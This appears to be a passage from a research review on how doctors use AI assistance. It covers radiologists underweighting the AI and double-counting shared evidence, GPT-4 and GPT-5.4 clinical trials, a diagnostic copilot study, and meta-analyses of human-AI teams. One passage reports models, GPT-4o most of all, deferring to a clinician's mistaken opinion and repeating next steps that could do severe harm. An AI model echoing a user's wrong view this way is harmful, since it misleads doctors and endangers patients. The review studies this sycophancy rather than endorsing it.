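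The best-fitting model includes both errors, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. In the example, the AI's ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of only 1.43 (4 to the power 0.26). The radiologist also shifts slightly toward even odds, because *d* is below 1.

| How the radiologist updates | Likelihood ratio used | *b* | *d* | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| Underweights the AI, but allows for the overlap | 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 34% |
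| Ignores the overlap, but uses full weights | 4 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Makes both errors, with the estimated weights | 4 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 40% |

In this example, a radiologist who makes both errors ends up closer to the right answer than one who makes either error alone, because underweighting the AI partly cancels the double counting. Persuading that radiologist to trust the AI more without explaining the overlap could easily push their estimate past 46 percent and toward 63 percent.

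### Why underweighting alone does no harm, and ignoring the overlap can

A doctor whose only mistake is giving an AI too little weight should still benefit from it. In the table, correct updating takes the radiologist from 30 to 46 percent, and underweighting takes them from 30 to 34. The underweighted estimate lies between the unassisted estimate and the correct one, so if it crosses the threshold for recommending follow-up, the correct estimate does too. Whenever the AI changes this radiologist's decision, the new decision is therefore the one a Bayesian with the same information would make. If the threshold is 40 percent, the radiologist misses the chance to improve the decision but does no worse than without the AI.

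This argument depends on the radiologist giving their own reading its full weight (*d* = 1). Agarwal and colleagues prove that with any other value of *d*, or with *b* larger than *d*, there are cases where AI assistance leads to a worse decision. They treat the argument as a good approximation because the estimate of *d*, 0.88, is close to 1.

Ignoring the overlap is different because the estimate can overshoot. A radiologist who goes from 30 to 63 percent would recommend follow-up at a threshold of 55 percent, though the correct estimate is only 46 percent. The estimate can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose 15 percent of patients have a finding, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30 percent. With no other information about the patient, this is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious patch on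 the X-ray and put the probability at 60 percent, the AI's prediction should lower that estimate, because the AI would usually give a patch like that a probability well above 30 percent. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would raise the estimate instead.

If the correct likelihood ratio is 0.6, the radiologist should lower their probability from 60 to 47 percent. With the estimated weights, they would instead raise it to 64 percent. Giving the AI a small weight makes this mistake smaller, but the radiologist still moves in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5 percent of cases, one of the two likelihood ratios would raise the probability and the other would lower it.

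Even without seeing the AI's probability, radiologists gave higher probabilities to cases that the AI rated higher, both among patients with a finding and among patients without one. The radiologists and the AI were evidently responding to some of the same features of the image. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them.

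Economists had already studied a simpler version of this error, called correlation neglect. Suppose two colleagues tell a doctor that a patient's kidneys are failing, and both are relying on the same lab report. If the lab mixed up the samples, both are wrong, so the second opinion adds almost nothing. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation neglect in belief formation*, showed experimentally that people combining several sources systematically ignore this kind of overlap. In the setting they studied, ignoring a positive correlation always leads people to react too strongly. Agarwal and colleagues use the broader term signal dependence neglect because real X-rays don't follow such a simple pattern, and ignoring the overlap can also lead people to move their estimates in the wrong direction.

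Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when correlation neglect makes an AI harmful. It depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When the overlap is low, people benefit from the AI even if they ignore the overlap. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes people perform worse, and only a sufficiently strong one helps. When it is high, assistance is never the best option in their model, and people do best alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

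Amin and colleagues also find that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, if the AI draws on a fixed pool of information. So an AI that reads the same X-rays more accurately would not necessarily help radiologists more. This result is theoretical, and they did not estimate the overlap for radiology. Their model assumes that people ignore the overlap but do not underweight the AI. Radiologists give the AI little weight, which would reduce the harm from ignoring the overlap.

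### How Agarwal and colleagues chose the model

The updating equation uses three numbers for each case. Two are the radiologist's probabilities with and without the AI, which the washout and before-and-after designs provide. The third is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction given what the radiologist had already seen, and nobody can observe it directly.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading. They used gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They trained the trees to predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's unassisted probabilities and the AI's predictions. Dividing the resulting odds by the radiologist's own odds gives the AI's contribution. This works only if the radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything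 that the radiologist and the AI both got from the image, which is a strong assumption. The calculation is simpler for the version in which radiologists ignore this overlap, because it compares the odds implied by the AI's prediction with how common the finding is in general.

Chance variation between readings can also distort the weights. To reduce this distortion, Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray, which depend on the same image but not on one radiologist's momentary slips. They then fitted three versions of the equation to 11,420 pairs of assisted and unassisted readings.

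| Model | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Radiologists allow for the overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Radiologists allow for the overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The J-statistic measures how strongly a model's errors are related to information they should be independent of, so lower is better. Statistical tests favoured the model that doesn't account for the overlap over the other two (p < 0.001). In all three models, *b* is well below *d*, so the evidence for automation neglect doesn't depend on which model is right.

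Agarwal and colleagues then checked the selected model's predictions about where the AI should help and where it should hurt. They used the two likelihood ratios to sort the unassisted readings into three groups.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Observed change in deviation | Selected model | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.208 |
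| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.085 |

A negative number means that radiologists became more accurate with the AI. The selected model predicts the correct sign in every row. A Bayesian would have improved in every row, and so would someone who underweighted the AI but allowed for the overlap. So ignoring the overlap may explain where the AI does harm. But the selected model predicts much smaller changes than the experiment found, and almost no change in the largest group, where accuracy clearly fell, so it leaves much of the size of the harm unexplained.

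The Bayesian column also overstates how much radiologists could gain from using the AI better. The trees learn how each radiologist's numbers relate to the panel's answers, so they also correct for radiologists who habitually report too high or too low. Some of the apparent gain comes from this correction, which doesn't require an AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists raise their estimates when an AI suspects something but hesitate to lower them, because missing a disease could get them sued. On average, radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and the AI helped them most clearly in those cases. This rules out the clearest version of the liability explanation, in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's.

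### How secure is the finding that radiologists underweight the AI?

The estimate of 0.26 takes the radiologists' numbers at face value, but people often use probability scales differently. One radiologist may say 30 percent for cases where the panel finds disease half the time, and another for cases where the panel almost never does. Agarwal and colleagues reran the analysis after converting each radiologist's unassisted probabilities into how often the panel had found disease at that level. Now *b* was 0.60 and *d* was 0.64. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, but the two weights were now almost equal.

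With these weights, the radiologist in the earlier example would report about 57 percent, above the correct 46 percent instead of below it. The comparison isn't exact because the analysis converted only the unassisted probabilities and left the assisted ones as reported, which may account for part of the drop in *d*. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to this conversion. That is fair for the findings that radiologists ignore the overlap and that the AI didn't help on average. It is less convincing for automation neglect, because radiologists may have underreacted to the AI's evidence and their own by nearly the same amount.

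The AI's probabilities may also have been too high. In the single-reading design, they averaged about 31 percent, while the panel found airspace opacity in about 16 percent of cases and cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13 percent. This comparison assumes that the average covers the same two findings. An AUC wouldn't reveal inflated probabilities, because it depends only on how the AI ranks patients. If the probabilities were too high, radiologists who took them literally would have raised their estimates too much, particularly in uncertain cases, even if they had allowed for the overlap perfectly.

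The equation itself may also have the wrong form. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested the same log-odds rule on 377 US residents who estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI assistant then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimates. Under a log-odds rule, people who are nearly certain should move little. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a Bayesian who starts at 50 percent to 80 percent, but one who starts at 5 percent only to 17 percent. Participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted an opinion they were nearly sure of, and hardly moved when it agreed with one.

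Two other rules fitted these data better than the log-odds rule. In the simpler one, people change their estimate only if it is inconsistent with the AI's message, and then move part of the way to the nearest consistent estimate. If radiologists behave like this, a middling AI prediction could pull them a long way from a confident, correct judgment that nothing was wrong. This would produce some of the harm that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to ignored overlap. But the participants in the photograph experiment were not experts, and their AI gave no probabilities, so the result may not apply to radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues did try a more flexible version of their equation, which gave almost the same threshold for recommending follow-up.

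The model comparison is also exploratory. Agarwal and colleagues had registered the two main findings before the experiment, but not the updating models or the tests between them. Kovach and colleagues point out that the first version of the paper compared the selected model with 11 others, and it did best. In a 2025 revision of that version, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) estimated the likelihood ratios with a different machine-learning method and reached the same two conclusions. That version was a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, and these aren't peer reviewed. In the 2026 version, a different statistical test gave the same estimates, and the same model did best when the analysis covered every finding for which the AI gave a prediction. These checks make it less likely that the result is an accident of one method, but they don't replace a new experiment designed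 to test it.

### What depends on the panel and the setting

The claim that the AI outperformed 78 percent of radiologists depends heavily on using the Mount Sinai panel as the standard. Agarwal and colleagues also scored everyone against the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment, about 16 per case. The two standards agreed on roughly 89 percent of cases, but under the second the AI beat only 43 percent of the radiologists, or 48 percent when the average came from readings without clinical history. Neither standard is obviously better, since the panel members were more specialized but fewer, and the participants may share mistakes that the AI doesn't make.

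The finding that the AI didn't help on average is more robust. Across six other scoring methods, the AI's effect on the deviation ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019. The improvement, about 3 percent, came from scoring radiologists against the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

The value of clinical history is less certain, because the panel that set the standard had seen it too. When the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, access to the history no longer improved accuracy. So part of the 4.0 percent gain may have come from radiologists and the panel reading the same notes, not from the notes making either more accurate.

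The experiment also tested only one academic AI, on two broad findings, and the radiologists' answers did not affect patients' care. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output, which is little experience compared with using an AI on their own patients for months and finding out when it was wrong. Radiologists with more experience of a particular AI might learn how much its errors overlap with their own. About 60 percent of the participants had used some AI tool in radiology before, but not necessarily one that gave probabilities.

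Agarwal and colleagues also argue that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. This proposal is based directly on measured accuracy, so it would still hold if the updating model turned out to be wrong.

The estimated weights are also averages over radiologists who behaved quite differently. With the AI, 48 percent of them improved, about what one would expect if the average effect is close to zero. Neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, though Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

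## What happens when doctors use a chatbot that outscores them?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment all saw the same AI prediction for the same X-ray, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the doctor types, and some doctors type nothing. A doctor can lose the benefit of a better-informed chatbot by not asking it, by asking in a way that gets a weaker answer, or by leaving its good advice out of the final decision. Only the last is discounting. The early trials measured the combined result, so they can't show which of the three happened.

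### Fifty physicians and six diagnostic cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that started much of this debate. It took place in late 2023 with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. All 50 US physicians could use their usual reference sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases about real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. The researchers also replaced telltale terms with plain descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

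For each case, the physicians filled in a grid with their three leading diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point. The findings, the next steps and the final diagnosis each earned zero, one or two points depending on how correct they were. Two raters graded each case without knowing which group the physician was in.

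The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent. The researchers refined a single "zero-shot" prompt, one with no worked examples, over several attempts, following published advice on prompting. A physician on the team entered it with the text and questions of each case, three times in separate sessions, and did not edit the answers. The raters graded these answers alongside the physicians' without knowing which were which. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, but the confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the estimate is based on 18 answers to only six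 cases.

The 92 percent is a median score on the whole grid, though it is often mistaken for a rate of correct diagnoses. Barney calls it "mean diagnostic accuracy" in *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses*, a news item from one of the participating health systems. The final diagnosis contributes at most two points to each case, so a physician could name the right disease and still lose points for not writing down the findings against the alternatives. GPT-4 could fill in every box in seconds, so some of its lead may come from thoroughness.

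Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians got less out of GPT-4 because its output is sensitive to how people phrase their prompts. This is plausible, since the physicians had no training in prompting and 9 of the 25 with access had used the chatbot at most once before. But the 2024 trial did not test this explanation, which later motivated *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of workflows in which the AI gives its opinion before or after the doctor. All 22 physicians whose chat transcripts survived used GPT-4, so none of them ignored it completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as hypotheses for the lost advantage.

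### Management decisions, where assisted physicians roughly matched the chatbot

Many of the same researchers ran a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). It tested physicians on management, meaning decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up, where several answers may be reasonable. The researchers randomly assigned 46 physicians to use GPT-4 plus conventional resources and 46 to use conventional resources alone. Each physician had an hour for up to five cases.

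The physicians saw each case in parts and could not go back to change earlier answers. Five people, including two generalists and two specialists, agreed on a scoring guide for each case (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, preprint). Physicians got points for every answer the panel found reasonable and lost none for wrong answers. Because the panels made the guides as thorough as they could, a score of 40 percent is neither a pass nor a fail.

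The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* includes a sample case about a 72-year-old woman who develops short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder surgery. One question is whether to start blood thinners and what would influence the decision. Physicians earn two points each for recommending blood thinners, considering the patient's preferences, and using a standard stroke-risk score, and up to three more for factors such as bleeding risk and how long the episodes last. The whole case is worth 23 points, and in the supplement's two example responses, one physician scored 21 and another scored 8.

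GPT-4 named the stroke-risk score but wrote that a definitive recommendation was hard to make, although the prompt included an instruction to answer yes-or-no questions directly. It also left out the patient's preferences, so it missed four of the nine points in the scoring guide. Its answer to another question refers to stage II kidney disease, which appears nowhere in the case. An invented detail like this doesn't lower the score when wrong answers carry no penalty.

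Physicians averaged 43.0 percent with GPT-4 and 35.7 percent without it, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7 percent over five runs of each case. The assisted physicians scored close to GPT-4 alone, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 points below it to 7 points above. GPT-4's lead over the unassisted physicians was not statistically significant either. The sample prompt also contains the whole case at once, so GPT-4 could use later developments to answer the early questions, while the physicians could not.

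Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7, and adjusting for both length and time reduced it to 3.3, which was still statistically significant. These adjustments may remove part of the real benefit, because a physician who adds a good point from the chatbot also writes a longer answer. In a separate rating of possible harm, similar shares of answers carried a risk of severe harm, 7.7 percent with GPT-4 and 7.5 percent without it.

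### Why the two trials came out differently

| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 |
| Cases | 6 | 5 |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted gain from access (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Adjusted change in time per case | 82 seconds less (not significant) | 119 seconds more |

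The scores are medians for the diagnosis trial and means for the management trial. The trials also awarded points for different things, so a point in one is not equivalent to a point in the other.

The benefit of access may have differed less between the two trials than the headlines suggest. The confidence intervals overlap, and the management trial had nearly twice as many physicians, which gave it a better chance of detecting a modest gain. The biggest difference was in the chatbot's own score. GPT-4 scored far above unassisted physicians on the diagnosis grid but only about 7 points above them on management. Assisted physicians could match it on management partly because that gap was smaller.

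The management scoring may also have made advice easier to use. A physician can add a good suggestion about follow-up to the plan without giving anything up, and loses no points for adding a bad one. To accept a different final diagnosis, physicians must give up their own. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the task, the available information, the scoring or the interaction could explain the contrast. The researchers did not vary these factors separately, so we can only guess which were responsible.

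### The NOHARM physician study

Newer models have not closed the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a test from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 version includes an April 2026 randomized study of 101 generalist physicians.

The test has 100 cases in ten specialties. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). An AI grader then matched each written plan to the list. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

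The score, called F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the plan's recommendations that the experts rated appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give far more weight to actions where a mistake could cause severe harm. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A plan with a precision of 0.9 but a recall of only 0.4 has an F1 of 0.55. Adding enough of the missing actions to raise recall to 0.6 at the same precision brings F1 to 0.72, so a doctor can score much lower by writing a plan that is correct but short.

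Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions. In one, they could use the internet and medical references but no AI. In another, they also had a chat window with GPT-5.4. When prompted for a complete but concise plan, GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on the test at the time. In the last, they could use anything they liked, including commercial AI tools for clinicians. The order of the conditions varied to balance out practice effects.

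Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The assisted physicians still scored below frontier models working alone, so the result is augmentation without complementarity.

The study also gives some information about the steps at which the model's advantage was lost. An invented example shows why the step matters. Suppose a chatbot, given the full case and a good prompt, would make 100 useful recommendations that a group of doctors would otherwise miss. The doctors open the chat for 70 percent of the cases, their questions bring out 80 percent of the useful recommendations in those cases, and they adopt half of what they see. Only 28 of the 100 reach the final plans. Perfect prompting would raise this to 35, opening the chat for every case would raise it to 40, and adopting every useful recommendation they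 saw would raise it to 56.

### Not asking

Wu and colleagues' chat logs contain 222 case responses from 72 physicians, which implies that the other 29 of the 101 physicians never sent GPT-5.4 a message, even in the two cases where the researchers had assigned it to them. If so, at least 58 of the 202 plans in the GPT-5.4 condition (29 percent) came from physicians who had not consulted it. These plans still count toward the condition's average because the main analysis groups plans by random assignment.

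The gap was wider when Wu and colleagues instead compared plans by whether the physician had used any AI. They warn that this comparison can't establish cause. Physicians who chose to use AI may have been better or worse doctors to begin with, or may have used it mainly for harder cases.

Failure to consult the chatbot looks like a smaller problem in the 2024 diagnosis trial, where every physician with a surviving transcript used GPT-4. But that count is per physician, so it would include someone who consulted GPT-4 on one case and skipped it on four.

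### Asking badly

Physicians who opened the chat in the NOHARM study averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and the number of messages they sent did not predict their scores. This doesn't show whether they prompted the model well. A single message containing the whole case may get everything useful out of the model, and physicians may send more messages when a case puzzles them, which would hide any benefit from asking more.

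The same researchers' tests of models without physicians give better evidence that wording matters. General-purpose models scored higher when the prompt asked for a complete plan. Every model scored lower when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the recommendations. A doctor who leaves out half the history or asks one narrow question will probably get weaker advice than the AI gave when tested alone, and may be right to reject some of it.

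A prompt can also contain the doctor's own opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first answered from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. These were simulations that used clinician input prepared in advance, so no doctor was typing to the model.

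When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain is copying, since the answer was in the prompt, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. This drop varied widely between models, with GPT-4o losing 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none.

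GPT-4o also repeated 90 percent of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as able to do severe harm, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 31 percent in its high-reasoning setting. For three newer models, prompts that signalled the clinician's uncertainty restored the lost diagnostic accuracy and kept the benefit of good input.

A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may therefore get back a version of their own opinion. The reply will look like an independent second opinion, and a doctor who treats it as one will count the same evidence twice, much as the radiologists did when they ignored the overlap between their own reading and the AI's. If the doctor's first idea is wrong, the chatbot may never offer the correct diagnosis it would have given to a neutral prompt, so the doctor would have no correct advice to discount.

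Nobody knows how much of this happened in the two GPT-4 trials. Lopez and colleagues did not test the 2023 version of GPT-4. The closest model they tested, GPT-4o, lost the most accuracy when the clinician was wrong.

### Not adopting what the chatbot shows

Wu and colleagues also compared the physicians' chats with their final plans. GPT-5.4 had often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out. The physicians had good ideas that the assistant had missed.

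The researchers calculated the score each physician would have received if they had added all of the assistant's recommendations from the chat to their own plan. These combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers to the physicians' questions. Those answers may be easier to beat than the same model's answers to the standard prompt. So the result shows that physicians could have scored higher by using more of the assistant's advice, but not necessarily that they would have beaten the best AI working alone.

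The combined plans do well partly because omission is the main kind of error on this test, accounting for more than 80 percent of potentially severe errors across the AI systems tested. Merging two lists with different gaps makes a more complete list, and this takes no skill at telling good advice from bad. Merging would work less well for a single diagnosis, where the doctor has to choose between two answers.

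Physicians probably didn't reject all of the recommendations they omitted. The AI grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions were counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not think they need to write down, even though the instructions asked for them. The experts also rated only medical harm to the patient, so a physician who left out a low-value test to save money could lose points for a defensible choice. Nobody recorded a plan before the chat began, so the omissions can't be converted into a rate of underreliance like the one from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study.

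Even so, the physicians had these recommendations on the screen, and including them would have raised their plans' scores. This is the most direct evidence from the chatbot trials that doctors leave good advice unused, a problem that better prompting alone would not fix.

### A copilot that speaks up without a question

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that makes suggestions without the doctor having to ask. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from an LLM. In 140 of them, chosen at random, the assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed a running list of likely diagnoses, along with questions and physical examinations to consider. In the other 120, it produced the same kinds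 of suggestions but didn't show them to the doctor.

The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, their list included the correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took about 11 percent longer with the assistant. The result clearly favours assistance, but the doctors without the assistant had no reference sources, whereas the unassisted doctors in the GPT-4 trials did. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

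Because the system generated suggestions in both conditions, the published counts show how often doctors would have reached the same diagnosis anyway.

| How often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| When the suggestion was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

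Showing doctors the assistant's suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 17 points, whether it was right or wrong. The increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant, but the results don't suggest that the doctors were good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They seem to have done better because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. Even when the right diagnosis was on the screen, they put a different one first in 16 of 89 consultations.

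The gain was also less certain when only the first diagnosis counted, at 9.2 points with an interval from −1.0 to 20.1. A doctor who can list three diagnoses can add the assistant's suggestion and keep their own, as physicians could in the management trial.

Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors, with or without its help. The intervals are wide, so the AI may have been better than the unassisted doctors, but this study can't show that the doctors benefited from any advantage the AI had, or that the doctors and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

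Assistance seemed to help most on hard cases. With the assistant, doctors did 44 points better on the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points worse on the easiest quarter. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the unassisted doctors in the same experiment got the case wrong. Because each case had only a few unassisted attempts, chance could explain some of this pattern, as it could when Agarwal and colleagues sorted X-rays by the radiologists' own readings. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory, and it would have to be replicated with new doctors before anyone could use it to decide when to switch the assistant on.

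## When does a doctor–AI team beat the AI alone, and when does it trail?

In the experiments described so far, doctors usually did better with an AI than without one, but rarely better than the AI alone. Reviews that pool many experiments find the same pattern when the AI alone does better than the person alone, but when the person does better, the team tends to beat both. A 2026 mathematical model offers an explanation based on how much information the AI has that the person lacks, and how much weight the person gives the AI's advice.

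### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Those papers reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

The experiments measured different outcomes in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If unassisted doctors average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and assisted doctors average 76, g is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

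| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

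The most relevant experiments for an AI that outscores doctors are those where the AI was better than the human. In these, the team trailed the AI alone by 0.54 but beat the human alone by 0.74, a larger gain than in experiments where the human was better.

Comparing a team with whichever partner scored higher biases the comparison slightly against the team, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. A team exactly as good as its better partner would come out a little below zero on average. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation, but it might account for part of the overall −0.23.

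The experiments also differed in how teams compared with the better partner working alone, and about 98 percent of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance (the I² statistic). The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any one hospital.

The averages above combine medicine with other fields. To illustrate the mix of participants, Vaccaro and colleagues cite three studies of doctors, along with studies of crowd workers and students. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate today's leading LLMs and often used simple classifiers. The averages may therefore not describe a doctor working with a current chatbot.

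The split by kind of task is also hard to apply to medicine. About 85 percent of the comparisons involved decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and only about 10 percent involved creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended, such as text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves much routine filling-in, which AI does well. Writing a treatment plan seems closer to creation than to choosing a diagnosis from a list, but the physicians who wrote plans with GPT-5.4 in the NOHARM study still scored below the best models working alone.

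### Why it matters who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, whose three tasks included the fake hotel reviews from the first section. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73 percent) were the same in every task. On the hotel reviews, people alone got 55 percent right, and the team scored 4 points below the AI. On photographs of birds, people alone got 81 percent right, and the team got 90 percent.

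Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but people's preference for their own answers would produce some of the same pattern even if their judgment were no better.

Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and consider only the cases where exactly one of them is right. On the birds, the person would be right in 61 percent of these cases. Participants who always kept their own answer would match the better partner, so they had to settle more than 61 percent of these cases correctly to beat both. The team's score implies that they settled about 86 percent correctly. On the hotel reviews, the AI would be right in 69 percent of such cases, so participants had to settle more than 69 percent correctly to beat it. They settled about 60 percent correctly.

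Sticking with one's own answer is therefore a good default only for the stronger partner. Doctors who discount advice by habit make few extra errors when the AI is worse than they are, but they make more as the AI overtakes them, even if they are no more stubborn than before.

### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

People might use an AI better if they could find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers to see whether participants had that chance. Studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on whether answers were correct.

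Teams without feedback averaged g = −0.17 (interval −0.37 to 0.00) compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, and teams with feedback averaged +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback was associated with better team performance at 84 percent, but they call this evidence tentative. None of the 74 studies randomized who got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Its direction stayed the same when they adjusted for each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined.

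The finding suggests that −0.23 is not a fixed property of people working with AI. Improvement is less likely in diagnosis than in a laboratory task, though, because feedback helps most when it is prompt and accurate. A radiologist may learn only months later that a reading was wrong, or never find out.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, report that two systematic reviews from 2026 found that clinicians using LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the gain varied with the model, the study design and the cases, and the risks of bias and publication bias were substantial. This is evidence that LLMs help clinicians, though the gain may be overstated, but it is not evidence that the team beats the LLM alone.

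### A model of capability and overlap

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out mathematically when a human–AI team should beat both the human and the AI working alone. In an earlier model by Amin and colleagues, which shares two authors with this one, people ignored the overlap between their evidence and the AI's but did not underweight the AI. The new model allows both errors.

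In the basic version, a doctor must decide whether a patient has a disease that half of all patients have. The evidence consists of separate, equally informative cues, such as a shadow on a scan or an abnormal blood test. The doctor and the AI each have some of the cues. The capability of each is the total strength of the cues it has, so more cues mean higher accuracy. Overlap is again the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has.

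The doctor adds the AI's evidence to their own, as in the log-odds equation for radiologists, after multiplying it by a trust weight. A weight of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. If the doctor ignores the overlap completely, the probability of a correct decision is

Φ( (*H* + *tA*) / √(2(*H* + *t*(*t* + 2*o*)*A*)) ),

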